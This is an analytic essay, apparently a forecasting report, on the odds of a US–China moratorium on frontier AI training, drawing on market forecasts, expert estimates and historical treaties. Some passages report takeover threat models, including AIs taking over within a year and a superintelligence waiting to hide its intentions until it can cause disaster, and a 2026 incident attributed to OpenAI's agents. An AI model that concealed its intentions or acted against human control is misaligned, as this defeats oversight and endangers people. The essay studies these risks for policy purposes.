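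The platforms could easily make their forecasts more useful by listing more questions that resolve within a year or two about events that would have to happen before a moratorium. Metaculus asked whether three or more frontier laboratories would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026, and the page for its pause question showed this at 10%. Similar questions about data centre inspections, or a first US–China text that limits training, would tie up little capital and give each platform's forecasters a track record on this subject before governments decide whether to adopt a moratorium.

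## Experts asked directly: workshops, interviews and published odds

Market prices come without reasons, but experts who answer a question directly usually explain themselves. Readers can check the explanation against later events, even if the question won't resolve for years. Many experts, though, give a verdict such as "unlikely" rather than a probability, which makes their forecasts almost impossible to score. Ten days before the September summit, for example, the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI. Don't count them out either* (2026), a title consistent with any outcome of the summit.

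### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop that produced an unusually detailed set of expert estimates. The participants were about 20 people, some of them Metaculus Pro Forecasters, whom the site picks for their accuracy, and the rest specialists in AI or AI policy.

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes how the workshop produced its forecasts. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how much companies and countries cooperated. The specialists named developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers then used the twenty or so most important developments to write questions about government policy and laboratory behaviour, which mixed teams answered.

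Each published figure is the median of only five or six answers on average. With five answers, the median is the third highest, so one person changing their mind can move it by several points. Aldred rated the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate, meaning that new information could easily shift them.

| Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% |
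| The US president publicly opposes AI racing | 2025 | 8.5% |
| The Chinese president publicly opposes AI racing | 2025 | 5% |
| Three of the largest AI laboratories jointly commit to constrain capabilities development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% |
| Restrictions on compute capacity | 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used | 2028 | 7% |

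None of these events is a moratorium. The treaty in the first row would only require the two countries to be open with each other about large training runs, so participants would presumably have given a treaty that stopped the runs much less than 16%. In August 2025, Metaculus's ordinary users also gave a 16% chance to any US–China treaty by 2030 that controls or monitors AI development. Their forecast covered about four and a half years, against more than six and a half for the workshop's, so it implies a higher chance per year (roughly 4% against 2.6%). Their question was also easier to satisfy, which may account for much of the difference.

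Participants gave a joint commitment by three large laboratories an even chance. Aldred described that estimate as somewhat pessimistic, but it now looks too optimistic. With weeks left before the deadline, the closest equivalent is the White House Accord, which does not limit what companies may build. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, but separately. Participants also gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a 25% chance of publicly opposing a race by 2025. He did not do so by then, but in September 2026 he told Fortune that America and China should not risk losing control of AI in their race to dominate it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

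The group's clearest miss was on the reporting of large training runs. President Biden made it compulsory by executive order in October 2023, five months after Metaculus published the 15% forecast. One such miss doesn't discredit the group, but it seems to have underestimated how quickly a willing president could act alone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a halt imposed only by executive order could end the same way.

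Participants gave US limits on training compute by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise. They often argued that a warning shot would win support for policies that politicians would not otherwise consider. But the definition of a moderate catastrophe was broad. It covered any disaster that led a head of state or senior minister from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern, and participants thought one was 80% likely by 2030. People who gave the 30% estimate were probably picturing something much worse than the definition required.

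Workshop participants also estimated what restrictions would achieve. One worry that spring was software such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model call itself repeatedly in pursuit of a goal and might let it improve the software around it. Participants gave this kind of self-improvement a 90% chance without restrictions and a 67% chance if governments restricted such calls. If the United States also banned the open release of the most powerful models, they put the chance at 60%, a third lower than without restrictions. They gave the first policy a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, and the two together 5%.

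They also thought compute limits could backfire. They put the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 at 68% with limits and 51% without, because limits would keep the leaders from pulling away by spending more. The group that studied this still expected the slower progress to outweigh the extra competition.

### A scenario in which the pause holds

In one of the four scenarios for 2030, "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen to keep AI at roughly GPT-5 level. Aldred gives no probability for it, but the participants assigned to it wrote a story about how it could happen. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 a terrorist cell uses a GPT-5-level model to hack email accounts and cameras and blackmail politicians in several countries, mixing real secrets with convincing fakes. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow. After an Interpol taskforce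 uncovers the campaign, the United States leads the world towards a treaty that bans training runs above about 10^28 FLOP. China resists, then complies because its access to AI chips depends on joining.

Parts of this came close to what happened. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and an alarming incident did occur in 2026, although OpenAI's own agents caused it.

The premises about China have proved much less accurate. In the story, China is at least five years behind and has not trained a model as good as GPT-4 when the pause begins, and only three American companies and the US government could build anything at GPT-5 level. In fact, DeepSeek-R1 was out by early 2025. Seth Center, who led the US State Department's delegation to AI talks with China in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Chinese companies are "only a few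 months behind ours" and that China now has several capable models.

The five-year gap gave Washington its leverage. Some of that leverage remains, since China has about one-seventh of America's computing power, according to Hindustan Times. But Chinese laboratories have ways around the shortage. In September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused them of systematically extracting data from American competitors, a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry defended the technique as standard industry practice. A government whose companies are months behind has less reason to accept a cap in exchange for chips than one whose companies are five years behind.

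The story's treaty also sets a limit of 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. So even in a story written to show a pause succeeding, the limit is much looser than they consider necessary.

### The signatories who did not expect a pause

In the same spring, two students on an MIT course asked people why they had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The paper was not peer-reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved how it presented them.

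Almost none of the signatories interviewed had signed with much hope that laboratories would pause for six months, and none was strongly confident that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Some signed without agreeing with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

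They gave two main reasons for doubting that companies would stop. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the probability was "probably not high", partly because no company trusted the others to stop too. Perilli pointed to ambition, saying that people who believe they have a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI will not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

Opinions of government were more mixed. John Edwards thought governments generally don't understand technology. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how fast the Biden administration was moving, though he expected it to make mistakes. He also described a common view among engineers that regulation has to wait for the first catastrophe.

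The interviewees are a small, self-selected group, but their doubts are more convincing because people who sign a letter asking for a pause are more likely than most to expect one. Over 50,000 people signed within two months, though signing did not necessarily mean expecting a pause. Many of the interviewees signed for other reasons, such as drawing attention from regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies a justification for being cautious, and believed they had slowed down.

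The signatories were right about 2023, but their reasoning needs some amendment for 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their training without waiting for a rival to do the same. Those pauses were short and partial, so distrust may still prevent a long one. An agreement between governments is meant to solve the problem Kuipers described, so doubts about a voluntary pause don't directly apply to a moratorium.

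### Scott Alexander's 15% and 40%

Scott Alexander, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, gives two estimates close to the probability that a moratorium would succeed in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, he gives a 15% chance that the talks would end in a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree on such a pause before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

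The second number is higher, even though only the first assumes that Washington is willing, mostly because it covers more time. The 15% covers one attempt by an administration that Alexander expects to mishandle the talks. The 40% covers the years until the late 2030s or early 2040s, when he thinks the point of no return is most likely to come, which leaves time for other presidents and for alarm to grow. Three independent attempts at 15% each would give a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85³). But the attempts wouldn't be independent, because whatever made the first one fail might also make the next one fail, so he must also think that later attempts have better odds.

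He sees grounds for hope because Chinese leaders have said they worry about AI, and because China is behind and so gains from almost anything that buys time. But China specialists in Washington tell him that Beijing is a bad negotiating partner. Verification schemes could also have undetected flaws, or leaders might not trust them. His 40% figure also takes into account the lobbying power of American technology companies, which may keep the United States from asking at all.

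Under the pause Alexander describes, each side would monitor the other's data centres and both would limit training to a slow agreed rate. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because algorithms would eventually improve enough for small groups elsewhere to race ahead. The 40% is therefore too high for a moratorium. It may be too low for any agreement called a "pause", because he thinks such a deal would probably be a mediocre compromise, and he does not count those.

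Alexander's 40% by 2040 gives little support to Manifold's 23% for a moratorium by the end of 2033, which looked too high beside Metaculus's treaty forecasts. Spread evenly over the years, his 40% comes to about 4% a year, or roughly a quarter by the end of 2033. But Alexander also counts slowdowns, and he expects the odds to improve with time, so his own figure for 2033 would presumably be lower.

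He also expects a pause to achieve only a modest amount. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and does not lower it to 12% (0.20 × 0.60) to account for a 40% chance of a pause, partly because pauses are likelier in worlds that were safer anyway and partly because he thinks a pause mostly delays the danger. Using what he calls fake numbers, he guesses that over a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself through each of bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. He still favours a pause, and regards one of about five years as an easy choice.

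An older estimate comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, a 2023 paper in which forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave a 70% chance that regulation would not derail AGI by that date. The remaining 30% is sometimes useful as a ceiling on the odds of a successful global moratorium, because it also includes other regulation that stalls AGI, such as national licensing rules.

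### Negotiators and diplomats

People with arms control experience have mostly given judgments without percentages. In 2026 Jeremie and Edouard Harris published *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*, an analysis based on interviews with negotiators. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which in 2024 produced the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. Liron Shapira, who interviewed them on his podcast Doom Debates, summarised their conclusion as saying there will be no treaty if the status quo continues.

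On the podcast, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators could block it even if China wanted the treaty. But his objection applies only to treaties. He and his brother expect a rogue AI incident that kills people, after which Trump would negotiate with Xi directly. Such a deal could avoid the Senate and still count as a moratorium under Manifold's criteria, which don't require a treaty.

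NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quotes Harris as saying in July that a treaty with China "is going to have to be on the table", which was notable because he is known as a China hawk. This is compatible with his statement on the podcast, which described what American politics would allow rather than what the situation required.

The diplomats who dealt with Chinese officials in 2024 put more weight on Beijing. Four people who attended the talks in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Center found his counterparts professional and courteous, but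 he also thinks they were seeking geopolitical advantage.

Both men think some change is possible. Sullivan points to the agreement that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which he calls "a breaking of the seal". Center sees more Chinese researchers taking the risks seriously and leaders speaking a little more openly about safety.

Judgments like these can go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers had almost no interest in formal discussions with China on AI governance. In September the United States announced a bilateral dialogue. Mehta may well have been right in May, although Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had already prompted officials to explore an emergency channel.

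Other pessimists expect an agreement to fail after it is signed. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, expect China to sign and then cheat. They would presumably give adoption a higher probability than Harris gives a treaty, and compliance a very low one. If Harris is right, attempting a treaty mostly wastes time, but if Dodge and Hochberg are right, signing one would leave the United States worse off than having no agreement.

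Optimistic assessments include just as few numbers. Altman suggested to Fortune that Trump and Xi should share a Nobel peace prize for a deal on AI, and said, "This is like a one-page document." One page could contain a promise to stop, but not the inspection system that would persuade either side to keep it. Altman's company would benefit if a deal restrained its Chinese rivals.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) offer a more careful optimism in *Ahead of Beijing*, which presents loss of control over AI as a concern the United States and China share. The three Americans travelled to China to discuss the risk about two weeks before the May summit, as researchers and policy practitioners rather than officials. Their trip is evidence that people in both countries can discuss the danger seriously, which the 2024 delegation found hard, but neither government had to offer anything.

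### What Chinese experts expect, and what China would gain

Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, made one of the few predictions specific enough to check. Before the September summit, he told Hindustan Times he was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two sides might take unilateral steps on safety and perhaps share more information, but were unlikely to take concrete bilateral steps such as setting up a joint working group. The summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. That is somewhat more than he expected but far short of a limit on training, so his caution holds up fairly well.

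Chinese proposals for the dialogue are also limited in scope. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises one expert who wants talks confined to high-risk issues such as cyberattacks, loss of control in autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command, with arrangements for incident reporting and crisis communication. Her list does not include training limits. She also warns against using AI security as a general excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security threats.

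The main disagreement is whether being behind makes China more willing to stop. Alexander says it does, because a pause would give it time. Center thinks Beijing may instead see a chance to keep selling its models around the world while American companies slow themselves down over safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that Beijing would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it is sceptical of partly because of the view that such negotiations weakened the Soviet Union.

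Center's scenario and Alexander's assume different kinds of pause. China gains most if the United States slows down alone, and in that case it has no reason to sign anything. If Washington would stop only under a joint agreement, Alexander's argument becomes much stronger. A shared limit would let Chinese companies catch up with American ones, then hold both at that level. But the United States would keep its much larger stock of chips and could pull ahead when the agreement ended, so China would have reason to want a long one.

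In September, Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with calls to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and crack down on chip smuggling. Chinese state media denounced the slowdown as a ploy to delay China's AI. To Beijing, the package looks like it would require China to give up chips as well as training runs, so a refusal would be little evidence of how China would answer an even-handed offer.

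### Short deadlines

Some of the people calling most urgently for a pause expect superintelligence very soon, which changes what counts as success. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Paul Christiano's prediction that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace. Mowshowitz himself thinks it is unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027, and says collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen the timelines. Neither view is a forecast that a pause will happen.

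In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) reasons from a similar premise. He suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes, so he looks for routes to aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. The three he considers most promising are persuading the laboratories to act without government, lobbying California for a law or executive order, and lobbying Washington if a major incident happens first. An international treaty is not among them, but he is judging what could happen in time, and a pause by American laboratories might still make a later treaty easier.

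The odds of a moratorium "before it is too late" therefore depend heavily on timelines. Alexander's figure implies an even rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, a moratorium has a 40% chance of coming in time if the point of no return is in 2040, and a 4% chance if it is a year away. The rate would surely rise if governments as well as researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but it would have to rise about thirteenfold for the one-year chance to reach 40%.

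### How a severe incident would change the odds

Pessimists and optimists agree most about the effect of incidents. Most of those who think an agreement is unlikely now can imagine one after a disaster, but they differ widely on what kind of disaster it would take.

| Source | Incident | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Aldred | A disaster that draws public concern from a senior official of a permanent Security Council member | Chance of US compute limits by 2025 rises from 10% to 30% |
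| Astral Codex Ten | A disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the 9/11 attacks or COVID in March 2020 | 50% likely before the point of no return, and would favour a pause |
| Shapira, quoting Harris | A rogue AI incident with a death toll, such as a month-long blackout that kills two million | Trump meets Xi to negotiate directly |
| Jurkovic | About ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident | Lobbying Washington for a pause becomes promising |
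| Hindustan Times, quoting Jiang | "Some accident or crisis" | Might be needed for concrete bilateral steps |

The Hugging Face incident is a partial test at the mild end. It was followed within months by OpenAI's training pauses, the US–China channel and the White House Accord, but not by a limit on training compute. It is hard to know how much of this the incident caused, since alarm over Mythos had already started officials talking in May. Still, the pattern fits Jurkovic's view that only something considerably worse would move Washington to a halt.

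Alexander's estimate may depend heavily on whether a warning shot occurs. He thinks one is 50% likely and gives a good pause a 40% chance overall. If, for illustration, he gave a good pause a 20% chance without a warning shot, his overall figure would imply a 60% chance with one (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40). Someone who accepted both conditional figures but thought a warning shot only 10% likely would put the overall chance at 24%.

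Alexander gives good reasons to doubt that a warning will come in time. He expects people to be slow to put AI in charge of dangerous systems, so a laboratory may reach superintelligence before AI controls anything important enough to cause a disaster. A superintelligence would probably be clever enough to wait, and companies could dismiss smaller failures as ordinary bugs. But he also notes that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than their stupid mistakes are disappearing, so a system could be competent enough to do serious harm and too erratic to hide its intentions.

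An incident could push governments to adopt a halt within weeks, but it would not create a way to verify one. Harris says the United States would need to make sure China stopped, and that today's technology can't do that with confidence, so the brothers want enforcement tools ready beforehand. A deal struck in a panic might also be badly designed. Alexander worries about bad design even without a disaster, because a poor pause could hand the lead to countries outside it.

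The conditional forecasts also reflect more than the effect of a disaster itself. A world with a severe AI disaster probably also has more capable AI and more worried experts, which would raise the odds of a halt even without the disaster. The workshop's jump from 10% to 30% therefore probably overstates how much the same incident would raise the odds in a world with less capable AI and less worried experts.

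The Council on Foreign Relations gives a historical reason for still taking the effect seriously. It says US–Russian nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later the two countries signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Council thinks China is sceptical about arms control partly because it never went through such a crisis. The 1963 agreements were modest, though, since both countries went on testing nuclear weapons underground for decades.

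## Past moratoria and treaties as a guide to the odds

The 1963 test ban was one of the few times rival governments agreed to stop doing something dangerous. Forecasters can use cases like it to estimate the odds of an AI moratorium without relying on opinions of Trump, Xi or the AI labs, but they still have to judge which past cases are comparable and which of them worked.

### From a reference class to a probability

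A forecaster starts by choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new one is compared. The forecaster then calculates the base rate, which is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If one attempt in seven succeeded, the base rate is about 14%.

The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the new case, which is easiest with odds. One success in seven means odds of 1 to 6. If the new case has a feature twice as common among successes as among failures, the odds double to 2 to 6, or 25%. If the feature is half as common among successes as among failures, the odds fall to 1 to 12, or about 8%. Starting from a count keeps the forecaster from basing the whole estimate on a vivid story, such as two leaders striking a deal after a disaster.

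A forecaster can judge past attempts at moratoria and treaties by the same four steps as an AI moratorium, replacing risk reduction with whether the attempt served its purpose. The resulting base rate has no deadline, unlike Manifold's 23% estimate.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

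Scholars disagree on why the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In two of these works, Zaidi and Dafoe blame early Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues say Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The second explanation matters for proposals that combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China, because Beijing has already called one such package a ploy.

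In the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty or inspections, and the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days, but the halt then held for nearly three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

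The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did better because it banned less. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The three original parties have kept to it for more than sixty years, and fallout dropped sharply. France and China stayed out and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980. The treaty did little to limit the arms race, since the superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

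### Biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk, and most of the work resumed. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), scientists universally observed the moratorium. Universal compliance can't be proven, but there is no well-known breach.

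The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the clearest success among the precedents, but it was also one of the easiest to achieve. It lasted months, covered a small field whose leaders knew each other, and began before there was a biotechnology industry. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than Paul Berg's group had feared, so it is hard to say how much harm the pause prevented.

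The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has fared much worse. Nearly every country has joined, including the Soviet Union, which expanded a secret weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention has no inspection system. It still did some good, because the United States and Britain really had given up their programmes and no government now openly claims a right to such weapons.

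The US pause on gain-of-function research was smaller. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when a system for reviewing such projects was ready. A government can easily enforce a halt on work it pays for, and this one lasted as long as planned. It is disputed whether the pause served its purpose, because the new system examined only a handful of projects, and in May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work again.

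Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so anyway and announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2019 Berg and 17 other researchers asked nations to commit to a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. No global moratorium followed, but dozens of countries prohibit the practice, and the only other confirmed birth is a third child from He's project.

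### Ozone and whales

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest precedent for an international ban that worked. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, a conservation paper, reports that 24 countries negotiated limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and that every UN member later ratified the treaty. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

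The ozone agreement grew in stages, which Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of a diplomatic forum on AI safety, recounts in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established shared definitions and a place to compare data, but set no limits. Weeks later researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer, and two years after that governments accepted binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Members complied because of a mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

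Some people violated even the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the violation became public.

The whaling moratorium is a less complete success. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Norway lodged a formal objection, as the rules allowed, and has hunted commercially since 1993. Japan kept whaling under an exemption for science and left the commission in 2019 to hunt openly. Still, the total catch has fallen by well over three-quarters since the early 1980s, and several species have recovered strongly. By 1982 the industry had already killed much of the whale population, so most countries gave up little by stopping.

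### Counting the successes

| Case | Adopted | Kept | Lasted | Served its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | – | – | No |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
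| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Heritable genome editing, calls since 2015 | No | – | – | No |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. A strict scorer counts a case as a success only if every entry is "yes". A generous one also accepts "partly". At least three reference classes are defensible:

| Reference class | Cases | Strict | Generous |
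|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt in the table | 9 | 2 (22%) | 5 (56%) |
| Attempts to bind several governments (leaves out the DNA and gain-of-function pauses) | 7 | 1 (14%) | 3 (43%) |
| Weapons agreements between rival great powers (the first four rows) | 4 | 0 (0%) | 1 (25%) |

The success rate ranges from 0% to 56%, and it depends about as much on how success is defined as on which reference class is used. The second class matches a global moratorium most closely. The third appeals to anyone who sees AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China. None of its four cases succeeded under the strict definition, but four cases are too few to rule out success.

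To estimate the odds that a moratorium works once governments have adopted it, a forecaster would drop the Baruch Plan and genome editing from the second class. Of the five remaining cases, one succeeded by the strict standard (20%) and three by the generous one (60%). These are conditional probabilities, so they are comparable to the 24% in the invented example earlier, not to any market price.

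Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, one success in seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 58% for the true rate. But they are famous cases, not a random sample, and they are not independent, since the 1963 treaty came out of the same negotiations as the failed moratorium. Changing a single verdict also moves the rate by 14 points. Counting Montreal as a failure because of the illegal CFCs would give 0%, while counting the whaling moratorium as a success despite Norway and Japan would give 29%.

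Governments have sometimes halted a profitable or militarily useful activity and kept it halted for decades. But even among the attempts that people remember, complete success is not the usual outcome.

### The attempts nobody remembers

Governments adopted five of the seven international proposals. That 71% rate is far too high to use as the chance of adoption for an AI moratorium, and it is three times the probability on Manifold. Historians tend not to write much about a proposal until it has got quite far, so many failed proposals are missing from the sample.

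The nuclear literature alone contains attempts missing from the nine cases. Before the war the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. Grace, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, considers the results limited or ambiguous. Niels Bohr appealed unsuccessfully to Roosevelt and Churchill for international control before the first bomb exploded. The 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months also belongs on the list. Adding these three to the nine cases, all as failures, lowers the strict rate from 22% to 17%. If there is one forgotten failure for every remembered attempt, all the rates in the table halve.

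Quiet successes are overlooked as well. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had used them widely, and no one is known to have cloned a human being. Neither gets much attention, because people rarely write about things that didn't happen. There are probably far more overlooked failures, since proposing a ban takes almost no effort, but nobody has counted either group.

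### What 224 studies of treaties found

There is much more evidence on a narrower question, whether treaties achieve their aims once states have joined. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched for every quantitative study of a treaty among more than two countries. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the work took ten years and that the team found 224 usable studies among 24,096 records from 11 databases. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 stronger studies in a meta-analysis.

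Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the study behind these findings, began his answer with "Not really" when asked the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

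This analysis covers the 53 treaties with evaluations good enough to pool, by the counts in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Some reports describe it as an analysis of 250,000 treaties, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design feature linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, advises governments that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

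The evidence for that advice is thinner than it sounds. According to Down To Earth, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28, which include all the security treaties, had any, so the finding about enforcement outside trade rests on two environmental treaties. It is plausible and fits the Montreal case, but no one has tested it on a security agreement, which is what an AI moratorium would be.

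The discouraging result on oversight is weak evidence against a moratorium that relies on verification, because oversight in a human rights treaty often means a committee that reads governments' own reports, which is very different from inspectors counting chips. The finding that treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have weaker effects, possibly because each extra party waters down the text, is clearly relevant. It favours the route that Scher and colleagues propose, in which the United States and China settle the terms and others join later. The Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries to universal membership in much the same way.

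Studies also found larger effects just after states signed than after they ratified, and none from a treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations change behaviour. Alternatively, some governments may sign to win praise. One study of the Convention against Torture found less torture a year after signing, and another found more. The researchers suggested that authoritarian governments may join for quick political advantage. A state could sign an AI halt for the same reason, particularly if membership came with access to chips.

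None of this provides a base rate. Hoffman and colleagues measured average effects, not the share of treaties that succeeded, so a forecaster can't turn "mostly failed" into 10% or any other figure. Their review also excludes two-country agreements, so it wouldn't cover a US–China deal. It is best used as a reason to give compliance and risk reduction, the later steps in the chain, lower probabilities than a treaty signing might suggest.

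### Why AI might be harder

AI is worth far more money than the activities in the table. Chemical companies could replace profitable CFCs with substitutes, but a company barred from training a better model has nothing comparable to sell. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* accepts Asilomar as a precedent but argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back the way scientific rivals can. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before share sales that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

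Speed is a second difference. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, and governments took 13 years to agree on cuts and another 23 to finish the global phase-out. That would be too slow if superintelligence arrives within a year or two, as some people expect. Some halts have come faster, though. Berg's moratorium took effect within months, and negotiators in Moscow finished the 1963 treaty in under two weeks, after arguing about a test ban since 1958.

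The third difference is that software is hard to see. The precedents show fairly clearly that states kept agreements when outsiders could detect a violation and broke one when outsiders could not. Nuclear explosions and CFCs leave traces in the air, and whaling needs ships. But Soviet germ laboratories looked like ordinary research institutes from outside, and an AI company working on better algorithms looks like any other office.

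The closest software precedent also went badly. In the 1990s, according to Homeland Security News Wire, the US government tried to build a consensus on limiting cryptography. Strong encryption programs spread around the world anyway, and Washington largely gave up its export restrictions in 2000. Ord, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even with wartime security. A halt that depends on controlling ideas would also be vulnerable to leaks.

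### Why AI might be easier

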